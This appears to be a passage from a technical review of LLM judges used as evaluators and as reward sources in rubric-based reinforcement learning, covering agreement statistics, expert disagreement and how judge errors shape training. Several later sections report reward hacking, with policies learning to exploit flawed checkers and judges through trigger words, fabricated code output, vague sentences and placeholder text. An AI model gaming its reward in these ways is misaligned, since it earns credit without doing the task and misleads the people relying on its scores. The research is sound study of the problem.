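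The bootstrap handles this without an estimate of ρ. It draws responses at random with replacement, keeps all the verdicts on each one, recalculates the statistic and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. If the sample has several responses to the same prompt, the procedure should draw prompts instead of responses, because responses to the same prompt share a rubric and often the same difficulties. Rao and Callison-Burch made 27 comparisons between Jev and LLM judges and found eight significant differences when they resampled responses. They still found eight when they resampled the shared prompts, questions or contexts.

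In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch report that adding five graded examples raised a judge's accuracy on the chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7%. Of 819 verdicts, 54 improved and 32 got worse. A standard test that assumes independent verdicts would give a p-value of about 0.02, but they did not run one because each student's answer has several verdicts. If this clustering increased the variance by half, the difference would no longer be significant.

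A comparison of two judges should use the same resamples for both. Hisada and colleagues resampled cases and set their selection rule before comparing the judges. They counted a judge as no worse than the best if the interval for the difference in macro-F1 stayed above −0.03. Among the judges that met this standard, they preferred one they could run themselves.

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Difference from the best (95% interval) |
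|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | −0.001 (−0.024 to 0.022) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default reasoning | 0.847 | −0.004 (−0.025 to 0.016) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium reasoning | 0.825 | −0.026 (−0.048 to −0.003) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | −0.056 (−0.086 to −0.026) |

They chose the Qwen model without reasoning. The 997 labels were enough to rule out GPT-6.1-Sol but not to rank the top three.

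### How much physicians disagree

Physicians in HealthBench disagreed on 22.5% of cases, each consisting of one response and one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* attributes 2.4% of the variance in their labels to the physician and 15.8% to the criterion, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Physicians therefore differ little in overall strictness. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

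The paper treats the remaining 81.8% as noise in the physicians' judgments, but that share also includes real differences between responses, because the statistical model has no term for the case. Two physicians disagree about 22% of the time, which accounts for a variance of 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. By this rough estimate, disagreement makes up about 60% of the total variance, which implies a Krippendorff's alpha between physicians of about 0.38.

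Physicians disagreed more when information was missing. For 8,526 cases, an earlier panel of physicians had recorded whether the prompt involved uncertainty.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical question with no settled answer | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Adding context to prompts might therefore reduce disagreement, although these categories explain only about 3% of its variation. The study can't show how much of the disagreement is random, because no physician judged the same case twice.

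The same paper argues that disagreement limits how well any judge can score, and that this explains GPT-4.1's macro-F1 of 0.709. But disagreement allows a higher score than that. Two physicians agree 78% of the time, and when they split, a judge always matches one of them, so its accuracy against individual labels could in principle reach about 0.89, with a macro-F1 of about 0.85. The best achievable accuracy is between 0.78 and 0.89, because two physicians sometimes agree by luck on a case that would divide others.

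A majority vote gives a more reliable reference. If three experts are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 94% of the time. Voting doesn't remove the mistakes they share. It also can't settle disagreements in most HealthBench cases, because 94.1% of the cases have exactly two physicians, so any disagreement between them is a tie. Dropping the ties leaves the easier cases. Rao and Callison-Burch instead report results separately for labels on which the raters were unanimous and labels on which they split.

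### Comparing a judge with people

Researchers often compare a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other, which is misleading if the two figures use different references. Hisada and colleagues' judge scored 0.851 against the final labels, while two physicians scored 0.756 against each other. Suppose each physician is right 85.8% of the time, with independent errors and evenly split labels. They would then agree on 0.858² + 0.142² = 75.6% of verdicts, because a mistake by only one of them causes a disagreement. Each physician would score 0.858 against the truth, about the same as the judge's score against the final labels.

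The leave-one-out comparison in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning* scored each physician against the others. It is fairer because it compared both the judge and the physicians with what was in effect a majority of three. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.930 (95% interval 0.915 to 0.945), and the physicians averaged 0.904 (0.888 to 0.919). Both scored lowest when judging whether a response applied evidence correctly to the patient, with 0.848 for the judge and 0.801 for the physicians. All the responses came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the figures may not hold for responses from other models.

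An LLM judge may exceed the human agreement rate and still read answers poorly. In a set of long answers from ChatGPT and Reddit users, Rao and Callison-Burch found that individual raters matched the rounded average of the other raters 55.4% of the time. The LLM judges matched the average of all raters 65.0% to 71.6% of the time, but a baseline that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer reached 68.1%.

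Two statistical tests formally compare a model with human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each annotator separately, allowing for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) is for data in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and tests whether agreement among the three falls.

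If either test relied on raw agreement, a judge that always answers "met" could pass it, just as GPT-4o beat the human figure on the data-center questions by marking everything as covered.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

Taking a majority vote assumes that each criterion has one right verdict. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench criterion that gave ten points if a response "incorrectly states that the herbal mix cannot definitely cure migraines", but that statement is correct. If a response makes the statement, an expert could mark the criterion "met" because the statement is there, or "not met" because it isn't incorrect.

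*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how the choice of a judge is affected when experts find both verdicts reasonable but have to pick one. Suppose 40% of experts accept only "met", 30% accept only "not met" and 30% accept either. If the last group chooses at random, 55% of the labels will be "met". If they always choose "not met", only 40% will be "met", and the majority verdict changes even though nobody's opinion of the response has. A judge for which either verdict is also acceptable may pick a different one from the experts, and this counts as disagreement.

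Guerdan and colleagues prefer to ask raters for every answer they consider reasonable. They prove that single answers are enough to recover this information only if each possible set of reasonable answers has its own option, such as "maybe" when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. HealthBench requires a response to satisfy every part of a criterion. This settles the common question of whether partly meeting a criterion is enough, but raters must still judge whether a response satisfies a vague part.

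They then tested how well different statistics select judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency. They measured success by whether the chosen judge would filter the same content as people, or estimate the same rate of a property such as toxicity. Judges chosen with single-answer labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with sets of acceptable answers. On the toxicity task in an earlier version of the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges and Mistral Small seventh when scored on single answers, but Mistral Small ranked first when scored on the sets.

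These results show what could happen but not how often it does, because the datasets contained only single human answers. Guerdan and colleagues simulated the sets of answers people would accept, varying the probability that someone who gave a negative answer would also have accepted a positive one. Selecting judges by Cohen's kappa or the other statistics that compare one label per item led to worse choices even when this probability was low. Using a statistic that compares the full distribution of answers worked nearly as well as using the sets until the probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

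Collecting sets for every item is expensive, but a small sample may be enough. In the simulations, 100 items with both kinds of answer were enough to correct the remaining labels and choose judges almost as good as those chosen with complete sets. For a rubric, experts would mark about 100 verdicts as usual and note whether the opposite verdict would also be acceptable in each case.

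## How verdict errors change a training reward

Agreement statistics count each verdict separately, but the training reward combines all the verdicts on a response and also depends on how the other responses in its group scored. These steps cancel some judge errors and amplify others.

### From a verdict to a group of rewards

A wrong verdict changes a rubric score by the criterion's weight divided by the total positive weight. It also changes the advantage of every other response in the group. In the earlier group of eight, six responses had a reward of 0.8, one had 0.6 and one had 0. Suppose the response with 0.6 failed a criterion worth 0.2, but the judge marked the criterion as met. That response's advantage would go from −0.28 to +0.38, so training would encourage it. The six responses with 0.8 would drop from +0.47 to +0.38, although nothing about them had changed. *MetaRubric* (Fan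 and Yoon, 2026) also points out that one wrong award can reverse the sign of an advantage.

If the judge had instead added 0.1 to all eight scores, every advantage would be the same as before. As with the met rates earlier, a judge with constant TPR and FPR gives a response an average score of FPR + J × (true score). Subtracting the group mean removes the FPR and leaves differences that are J times the true ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026) give this result in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, and add that it is exact only for methods that stop after subtracting the mean. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which introduces a further factor that *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives.

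That division reduces the harm from a small J. If a judge shrank every difference to 55% of its true size and made no random errors, the standard deviation would also shrink to 55%, and the advantages would match the expert's exactly. The harm depends on the size of J relative to the noise that wrong verdicts add. Correcting for known error rates by replacing each reward y with (y − FPR) ÷ J has no effect if it is done before GRPO standardises the rewards, because standardising cancels the correction. The published methods correct for noise after that step.

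### A single binary reward

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse the simplest case, in which the reward is one verdict. Let m be the share of the policy's responses to a prompt that are good, and q the share that the judge credits. The judged rewards have a standard deviation of √[q(1 − q)], and the average advantage of good responses exceeds that of bad ones by

advantage gap = J ÷ √[q(1 − q)]

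In their model, the share of good responses changes at a rate proportional to this gap multiplied by [m(1 − m)]². If J is positive, the share rises towards 1, provided the policy sometimes produces good responses at the start. If J is zero, the share drifts, and if J is negative, training makes the policy worse. A noisy judge with a positive J therefore delays learning but doesn't change its outcome.

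Rad and colleagues do not compare their result with phi, but the comparison takes one line of algebra. Since phi = J × √[m(1 − m) ÷ (q(1 − q))],

advantage gap = phi ÷ √[m(1 − m)]

At a fixed met rate, the denominator is the same for every judge, so the gap ranks judges in the same order as phi, not J. At a met rate of 90%, the gap is 1.79 for judge A and 1.80 for judge B, although B has a much higher J. At 50%, the gap is 1.17 for A and 1.50 for B.

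To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python problems and randomly flipped the unit test results. They ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | TPR | FPR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 14.6% |
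| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 20.8% |

The sign of J predicts the direction of learning. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy settings would catch up with the clean one.

Of the two settings with a J of 0.3, the one with false positives did worse. The advantage gap explains this better than how fast errors disappear late in training. Rad and colleagues connect the result to that late rate, but their formulas make it faster in the setting that did worse. If all the problems were equally hard, the advantage gap at the start would be 1.56 for the strict checker and 0.68 for the lenient one. Groups of eight narrow this lead, because the strict checker would reject all eight solutions in about 73% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. Allowing for that, the strict checker's signal is still about 25% stronger.

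### Ten criteria

Now suppose that a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, that errors are independent, and that two responses to a prompt differ by one criterion. On average the judge credits the better response with J more criteria than the other. Each met criterion adds TPR × (1 − TPR) to the variance of that difference, and each unmet one adds FPR × (1 − FPR). If the responses meet five and four criteria, there are nine met and eleven unmet criteria between them, so for judge A

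expected gap ÷ noise = 0.55 ÷ √(9 × 0.0475 + 11 × 0.24) = 0.31

The table gives this ratio for three pairs of responses, along with phi at the met rate of each pair (45%, 85% and 95%).

| Criteria met | Gap ÷ noise, A | Gap ÷ noise, B | Phi, A | Phi, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 9 and 8 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 10 and 9 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Judge B is better for the first two pairs and judge A for the third. When responses fail many criteria, A's false credits add most of the noise. When responses meet nearly all criteria, A has few chances to give false credit, and B's 15% chance of rejecting each met criterion matters more. The better judge therefore changes as the policy improves, even if both judges' error rates stay the same.

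Phi changes hands at the same point because, if m is the met rate of the pair,

gap ÷ noise = phi ÷ √[20m(1 − m)(1 − phi²)]

and the right-hand side rises with phi. For these two judges the switch comes at a met rate of about 90%. Kappa would switch from B to A earlier, at about 84%, and J would never switch.

The number of comparisons needed to average out the noise is inversely proportional to the square of the ratio. On the weakest pair of responses, A needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons as B, while on the strongest, B needs only about 1.2 times as many as A. Under these assumptions, B would be the safer choice for a policy that starts out meeting half the criteria.

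Unequal weights reduce the benefit of having many criteria. If the noise has the same variance on every criterion, *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) shows that the noise in the score is what an equally weighted rubric would have with

(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

criteria. Dividing by the positive weights, as the rubric score does, the seven criteria of the bicarbonate rubric are worth 484 ÷ 89, or about 5.4. Longer rubrics also make single criteria harder to detect. Quadrupling the number of criteria at the same met rate halves the noise in the score, but it cuts the value of one criterion to a quarter, so the ratio for two responses one criterion apart is halved.

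A real judge is also better at some criteria than others. Meeting a criterion raises the reward, on average, by the criterion's weight times the judge's J on it. If a judge had a J of 0.3 on the safe bicarbonate dose (weight 5) and 0.9 on the accurate use of the patient's values (weight 3), a safe dose would add an average of 1.5 points and accurate values 2.7, so the reward would favour accurate values. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) studies the same problem in judges that return probabilities, and finds that equally weighted criteria can add unequal amounts to the reward even when the judge correctly separates met criteria from unmet ones.

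A pooled statistic hides how errors concentrate in a few criteria. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected 0.1% of present ones, which gives a Youden's J of about 0.90. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors.

### Ties and reward variance

A group in which every response gets the same reward teaches the policy nothing, as *ExTra* (2026) proves formally. For a binary reward and a group of G responses, *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability of this as

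q^G + (1 − q)^G

At a met rate of 90%, all eight verdicts in a group would be identical 43% of the time for the expert, 41% for judge A and 13% for judge B, and they are always identical for judge C.

B's low figure is not a strength, because when all eight responses are good, B wrongly rejects at least one of them in 73% of groups, compared with 34% for A. If only one response is rejected, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of −2.65 whether or not the rejection is correct, so a small amount of noise produces a full-sized update.

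Rubric scores tie less often than single verdicts. *ARBOR* (2026), which trains search agents, found that adding rubric scores separated the responses in 32% to 42% of the groups that were tied under a reward for the final answer. Ties are still common between similar responses. The outcomes for the pair that meets ten and nine criteria are as follows.

| | Correct order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
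| Judge A | 53% | 32% | 15% |
| Judge B | 57% | 22% | 21% |

B gets the order right more often, but also wrong more often. No statistic computed on single verdicts measures these three shares.

Adding up points can also give the same score to responses that met different criteria. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) replace the total with an estimate of quality. They use a model from exam statistics that gives each criterion a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. With sharpness held equal across criteria, their method separated 83.3% of the medical response pairs that met equal numbers of criteria, and 39.3% of the science pairs. They also prove that once criteria differ in these two properties, no fixed set of weights gives the best signal-to-noise ratio at every level of quality. The model assumes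 that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, which is doubtful for a rubric like the bicarbonate one, since a response can be excellent apart from a dangerous dose.

Rewards that are nearly tied can also slow training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score whole responses without a rubric. They define reward variance as the variance of the rewards over a policy's responses to one prompt, and accuracy as the share of response pairs the reward model orders correctly. They prove that as reward variance falls, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, however accurate the model is. A reward model can order every pair correctly and still give all the likely responses almost the same reward.

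In the main experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy was trained separately with five trained reward models, a stronger model that served as the true reward, and a copy of the true reward that kept its ordering of responses but shrank the differences between their rewards. The compressed copy had perfect accuracy, yet it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, the five trained ones and the compressed copy, which was built to show that an accurate reward model can still improve a policy slowly.

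The result applies less directly to GRPO, because the main experiments used an algorithm that subtracts a baseline from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which undoes a uniform compression of the rewards but can't separate exact ties or remove noise.

Random verdicts also produce high variance, so high variance alone doesn't make a reward good. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models. Training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own reward the most, but the model was too inaccurate to raise the true reward as much. The best reward model also depended on which policy they trained.

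Some methods deliberately increase the spread of scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) observes that graded scores on a criterion often bunch together, so it stretches them within each group before adding them up. This helps if the small differences are real, but it also amplifies any that are noise.

### Errors shared across criteria

The ten-criterion example assumed independent errors. If one good part of a response leads a judge to credit the rest too generously, the errors are positively correlated and cancel less. With a correlation of 0.2 between errors on the ten criteria, the variance of the noise is 2.8 times as large, by the formula used earlier for resampling. Judge B's ratio for the middle pair would drop from 0.48 to about 0.29, while its TPR, FPR, J and phi would not change.

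Psychologists call this tendency the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it as the correlation between a judge's leftover errors on different traits of the same essay. The median across judges was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another. No judge had a higher correlation than the more halo-prone of the two human raters on either set. The correlations depend so heavily on the method that the same human raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26 in one analysis and between 0.36 and 0.59 in another.

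The usual precaution is to judge each criterion in a separate call, as Rao and Callison-Burch do. This takes many calls in training, because the judge has to assess every response at every step. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) puts up to four criteria in each request, and other training studies put the whole rubric in a single request.

Separate calls don't help when the criteria depend on each other. The second bicarbonate criterion requires the safer dose, and the fourth requires the calculation followed by that dose, so a response that meets the fourth will almost always meet the second. A judge that misreads the dose may credit both, raising the score by 8/22, or 0.36. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, argues that adding up weights as if criteria were independent amplifies local errors in this way.

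Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent.

Errors shared across *responses* have the opposite effect. If a judge wrongly credits the same criterion in all eight responses, the error cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, but the criterion no longer influences training.

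### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

So far the errors have been random, meaning that nothing the policy writes can make one more likely. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when errors depend on the response. They trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, where the right answer is always known, and built specific mistakes into the program that checked the answers.

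| Mistake in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | collapse |

The checker that rejected English had a J near zero at the start, because almost every answer was in English. The theory for random errors would predict almost no learning. Instead, one model learned to answer in Chinese, after which the checker worked normally.

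False positives were worse because the policy learned to produce them. When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and the policy had little left to learn from because almost every response was rewarded. The two trigger words had different effects because the policy trained with "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly correct working, while the one trained with "python" wrote code-like text and made up the output instead of doing the calculation.

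A lower initial error rate didn't guarantee a better result. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial FPR and so raised J, but final accuracy was worse, probably because the reward pushed the policy's answers consistently too high or too low. Gupta and Joshi note that no theory comparable to Rad and colleagues' yet covers errors a policy can exploit.

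Rubric judges make this kind of error. In an example from Fan and Yoon, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge credits it anyway. A policy could earn that credit on many prompts with the same vague sentence.

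To measure the problem, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied one criterion. As a control, they had it delete only generic statements from the same responses.

| Judge | Credit kept after deleting the required content | Credit kept after deleting generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

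If the first column is read as an FPR and the second as a TPR, J is 0.11 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.25 for GPT-5.4-mini. The columns are not the judges' ordinary error rates, because the test used only criteria the judges had already credited, and a few deletions may have been incomplete. But a policy will produce responses that sound right and lack the required content if they earn the same reward for less effort. A sample of ordinary responses may contain few of these.

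When Fan and Yoon trained a policy with each judge, the training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger judges fell. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar study of medical rubrics. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that should not have been credited grew from 39% to 65% during training, but there was no such trend with a strong judge.

### Overclaiming during training

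*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked this process by grading a policy every 20 steps with the training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The test questions came from benchmarks that the policy had not trained on. On medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

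Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias could not produce this split, since it would only shift one curve up or down. The same is true of any judge with fixed error rates and a positive J, because its average score must rise and fall with the true average. So either the training judge's error rates changed as the policy changed, or the stronger judge's did. The second possibility is hard to rule out. But late in training, the policy's responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which suggests that it had learned to produce what the training judge scored highly.

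They measure the problem with the overclaim fraction, the share of all criteria that the training judge marks met and the stronger judge marks not met. This is FP divided by all verdicts, or (1 − m) × FPR, so it depends on the met rate as well as on the judge. The next table uses their verdicts at step 600 for an 8-billion-parameter policy, with the stronger judge in place of the expert. "Dropout" is the remedy they propose, at a rate of about 50%.

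| | Medicine | Medicine, dropout | Science | Science, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met rate | 48.7% | 52.3% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| Overclaim fraction | 41.5% | 37.9% | 43.4% | 34.7% |
| FPR | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| TPR | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| J | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

By this point the training judge was crediting about four in five unmet criteria. It almost never rejected a met one.

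Rubric dropout removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so no single criterion is rewarded every time. All responses in a group are scored on the same reduced rubric, which keeps their rewards comparable. Over steps 400 to 600, a dropout rate of about 50% raised the average score given by the stronger judge by 2.0 points on medicine and 7.0 on science. Peak scores hardly changed, so the benefit came from a slower decline afterwards.

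The table suggests that dropout improved the responses more than it reduced the judge's errors. The policy meeting more criteria accounted for about four-fifths of the fall in overclaiming on medicine and about two-thirds on science. The FPR on medicine barely moved. A lower overclaim fraction therefore doesn't by itself show that a policy has stopped exploiting its judge.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, the requirement is removed entirely only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across two subjects and three model sizes. Nearly all of these comparisons used one training run per setting.

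Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary most within a group, which should strengthen the training signal. On medicine, the stronger judge's score was 1.2 points lower than with ordinary training, and the overclaim fraction was higher. They suggest that the method gives the most weight to the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

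## Which statistics have predicted training results

To test whether an agreement statistic predicts training results, researchers can train copies of one policy with different judges and compare the results with the judges' scores on that statistic. This can show which of two statistics predicts better only if they rank the judges differently. If half the criteria are met, for example, balanced accuracy equals raw accuracy and kappa equals J, so no result could favour one statistic in either pair over the other. Most experiments also compare only a handful of judges, with one run each, because training is expensive.

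### The effect of changing the judge

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with five different judges. They used the same judge instructions throughout, and the same rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues. They tested the medicine-trained policies on the English part of HealthBench and the science-trained policies on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

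The medical scores rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge, so the gain with the best judge was roughly double the gain with the worst. The science scores, averaged over five training runs per judge, ranged from 0.345 to 0.406.

This experiment can't compare agreement statistics for binary verdicts, because each judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating. It also shows that the ranking of judges can depend on how the final test is set up. Training with several of the judges made the policy's responses much longer. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench questions with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 0.208, below the untrained policy's 0.266, and 97% of its responses reached the limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, all five policies scored at least 0.296.

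Disagreement between judges was also useful for deciding which responses to leave out of training. Training on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings gave a score of 0.307, between the scores for each judge alone (0.296 and 0.338). When Liu and colleagues left out the roughly 5% of responses on which the two judges disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347. Krippendorff's alpha summarises disagreement in one number, so it could not have identified those responses.

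### Macro-F1 and the probe judges

Xie and colleagues compared five training judges. Four were their probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of Qwen3 models of different sizes. The fifth was Qwen3-8B writing its verdicts as text. The researchers first measured each judge's macro-F1 against GPT-4o's verdicts on 600 responses to science questions. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with each judge, using GRPO with four responses per prompt, and had GPT-4o grade the resulting policies on 100 other questions.

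| Judge | Macro-F1 | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| Qwen3-8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |
| Qwen3-0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| Qwen3-1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| Qwen3-4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| Qwen3-8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |

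Every judge improved the policy a great deal, but macro-F1 did not predict by how much. The judge with the highest macro-F1 trained the worst policy, and the one with the lowest trained the second best. The rank correlation over the five judges is −0.5, which could easily arise by chance with so few judges. The intervals for the best and worst policies overlap slightly, and they leave out variation between training runs. More notably, macro-F1 differed by up to 0.255 between the written verdicts and the probes without any clear benefit to the policy.

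Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave rewards that were too similar. They examined eight response groups from the end of training for three of the judges. The 8B probe gave every response a reward above 0.95. The average standard deviation within a group was 0.0005 for the 8B probe, 0.032 for the 1.7B probe and 0.102 for the written verdicts.

This explanation is incomplete. GRPO rescales the rewards, so similar rewards do harm mainly when the remaining differences between them are noise. Similar rewards may be a result of bad training as well as a cause. By the end, the 8B probe gave its policy an average reward of 1.000, while GPT-4o gave the same policy 0.506 on the reserved questions. One response to a reserved question scored zero and contained repeated fragments of chat formatting. The policy may have learned to write text that the probe overrated, and measuring macro-F1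 beforehand on ordinary responses would not have revealed this.

The macro-F1 figures also describe different probes from the ones that supplied the rewards. Xie and colleagues fitted the tested probes on 2,400 labeled responses and the reward probes on only 500. The smaller set probably mattered little for the 1.7B model, since cutting its probe's training set from 1,000 questions to 250 lowered macro-F1 only from 0.834 to 0.818. It may have mattered more for the 8B model, whose probe has more inputs to fit to the same labels and could more easily become overconfident.

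Another difficulty is that GPT-4o both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the policies, so the probes, unlike the written judge, had learned the final grader's preferences. In a blind check, members of the research team preferred the policy trained with the 1.7B probe on 72 of 100 questions and the untrained policy on six. That supports the overall gain, but the check didn't compare policies trained with different judges. The comparison of judges also uses only macro-F1, so it can't show whether kappa, J or phi would have predicted the training results better.

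### Ties and the direction of errors

Zhang and colleagues held the judge fixed and varied the format of its verdicts. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with each of two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, on medicine and on science. They tested each trained policy on two question sets per field, which gave 16 comparisons between any two formats. The final grader was GPT-OSS-120B, a model larger than either judge and one of the three used to produce the reference labels.

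Ratings from 0 to 10 produced a better policy than true/false verdicts in 10 of the 16 comparisons. That is weak evidence by itself, since a fair coin would give at least 10 heads in 16 tosses 23% of the time. But ratings did better in seven of the eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B and in three of eight with the smaller judge, so they may help when the judge is good enough to use the scale. Ratings also reduced the share of tied responses in every combination of policy, judge and field.

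Zhang and colleagues report that ratings were not consistently more accurate than true/false verdicts, and that with GPT-OSS-20B they were less accurate in all four combinations. But the two accuracies are different quantities. Verdict accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the majority vote, while rating accuracy is one minus the average distance from the reference models' mean rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge that rated everything 5 would score at least 0.5. The figures therefore don't show that a less accurate judge trained a better policy.

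Their other experiments all use true/false verdicts, which makes the comparison fairer. In one, the judge explained its verdict before giving it, explained it afterward, or gave no explanation. Explaining afterward produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. The next table compares the two orders for the smaller judge. A tied pair is two responses in a group with the same reward.

| Policy and field | Tied pairs, explanation first | Tied pairs, verdict first | Test scores, explanation first | Test scores, verdict first |
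|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | 36.3% | 43.7% | 0.140, 0.266 | 0.153, 0.275 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 32.5% | 33.9% | 0.371, 0.302 | 0.414, 0.346 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 38.0% | 45.5% | 0.260, 0.313 | 0.261, 0.324 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 26.3% | 33.6% | 0.558, 0.516 | 0.572, 0.528 |

Giving the verdict first led to more ties in every row and to higher scores on all eight tests. In a more extreme case, GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical responses without explanations. All eight rewards were identical in 38.8% of groups, compared with 6.2% when it explained first, yet the test scores were almost the same (0.262 and 0.323 without explanations, 0.261 and 0.321 with them). So the tie rate doesn't reliably predict training results. It counts ties between equally good responses as well as ties that hide a real difference, and these figures cover only the first 80 steps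 of one run.

Batching all of a rubric's criteria into one request uses fewer calls, but it produced a better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. Batching raised the smaller judge's TPR and lowered its TNR, and the judge's "met" verdicts increased most on criteria in the first part and middle of the rubric. Zhang and colleagues reverse the verdicts on penalties before calculating these rates, so a positive always helps the response. Ties on science questions rose from 32.5% to 57.0% of pairs for one policy and from 26.3% to 63.6% for the other.

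Giving the verdict first also tended to raise the TPR and lower the TNR, but it improved training. So a shift towards leniency accompanied better policies in one experiment and worse ones in the other. Overall accuracy fits both results somewhat better. Verdict-first judging was the most accurate of the three formats in five of eight settings, and batching lowered accuracy in seven of eight. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better judgments aren't always more useful in training, but their experiments with true/false verdicts are compatible with accuracy being a rough guide to training results.

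### Thirty judges of phone tasks

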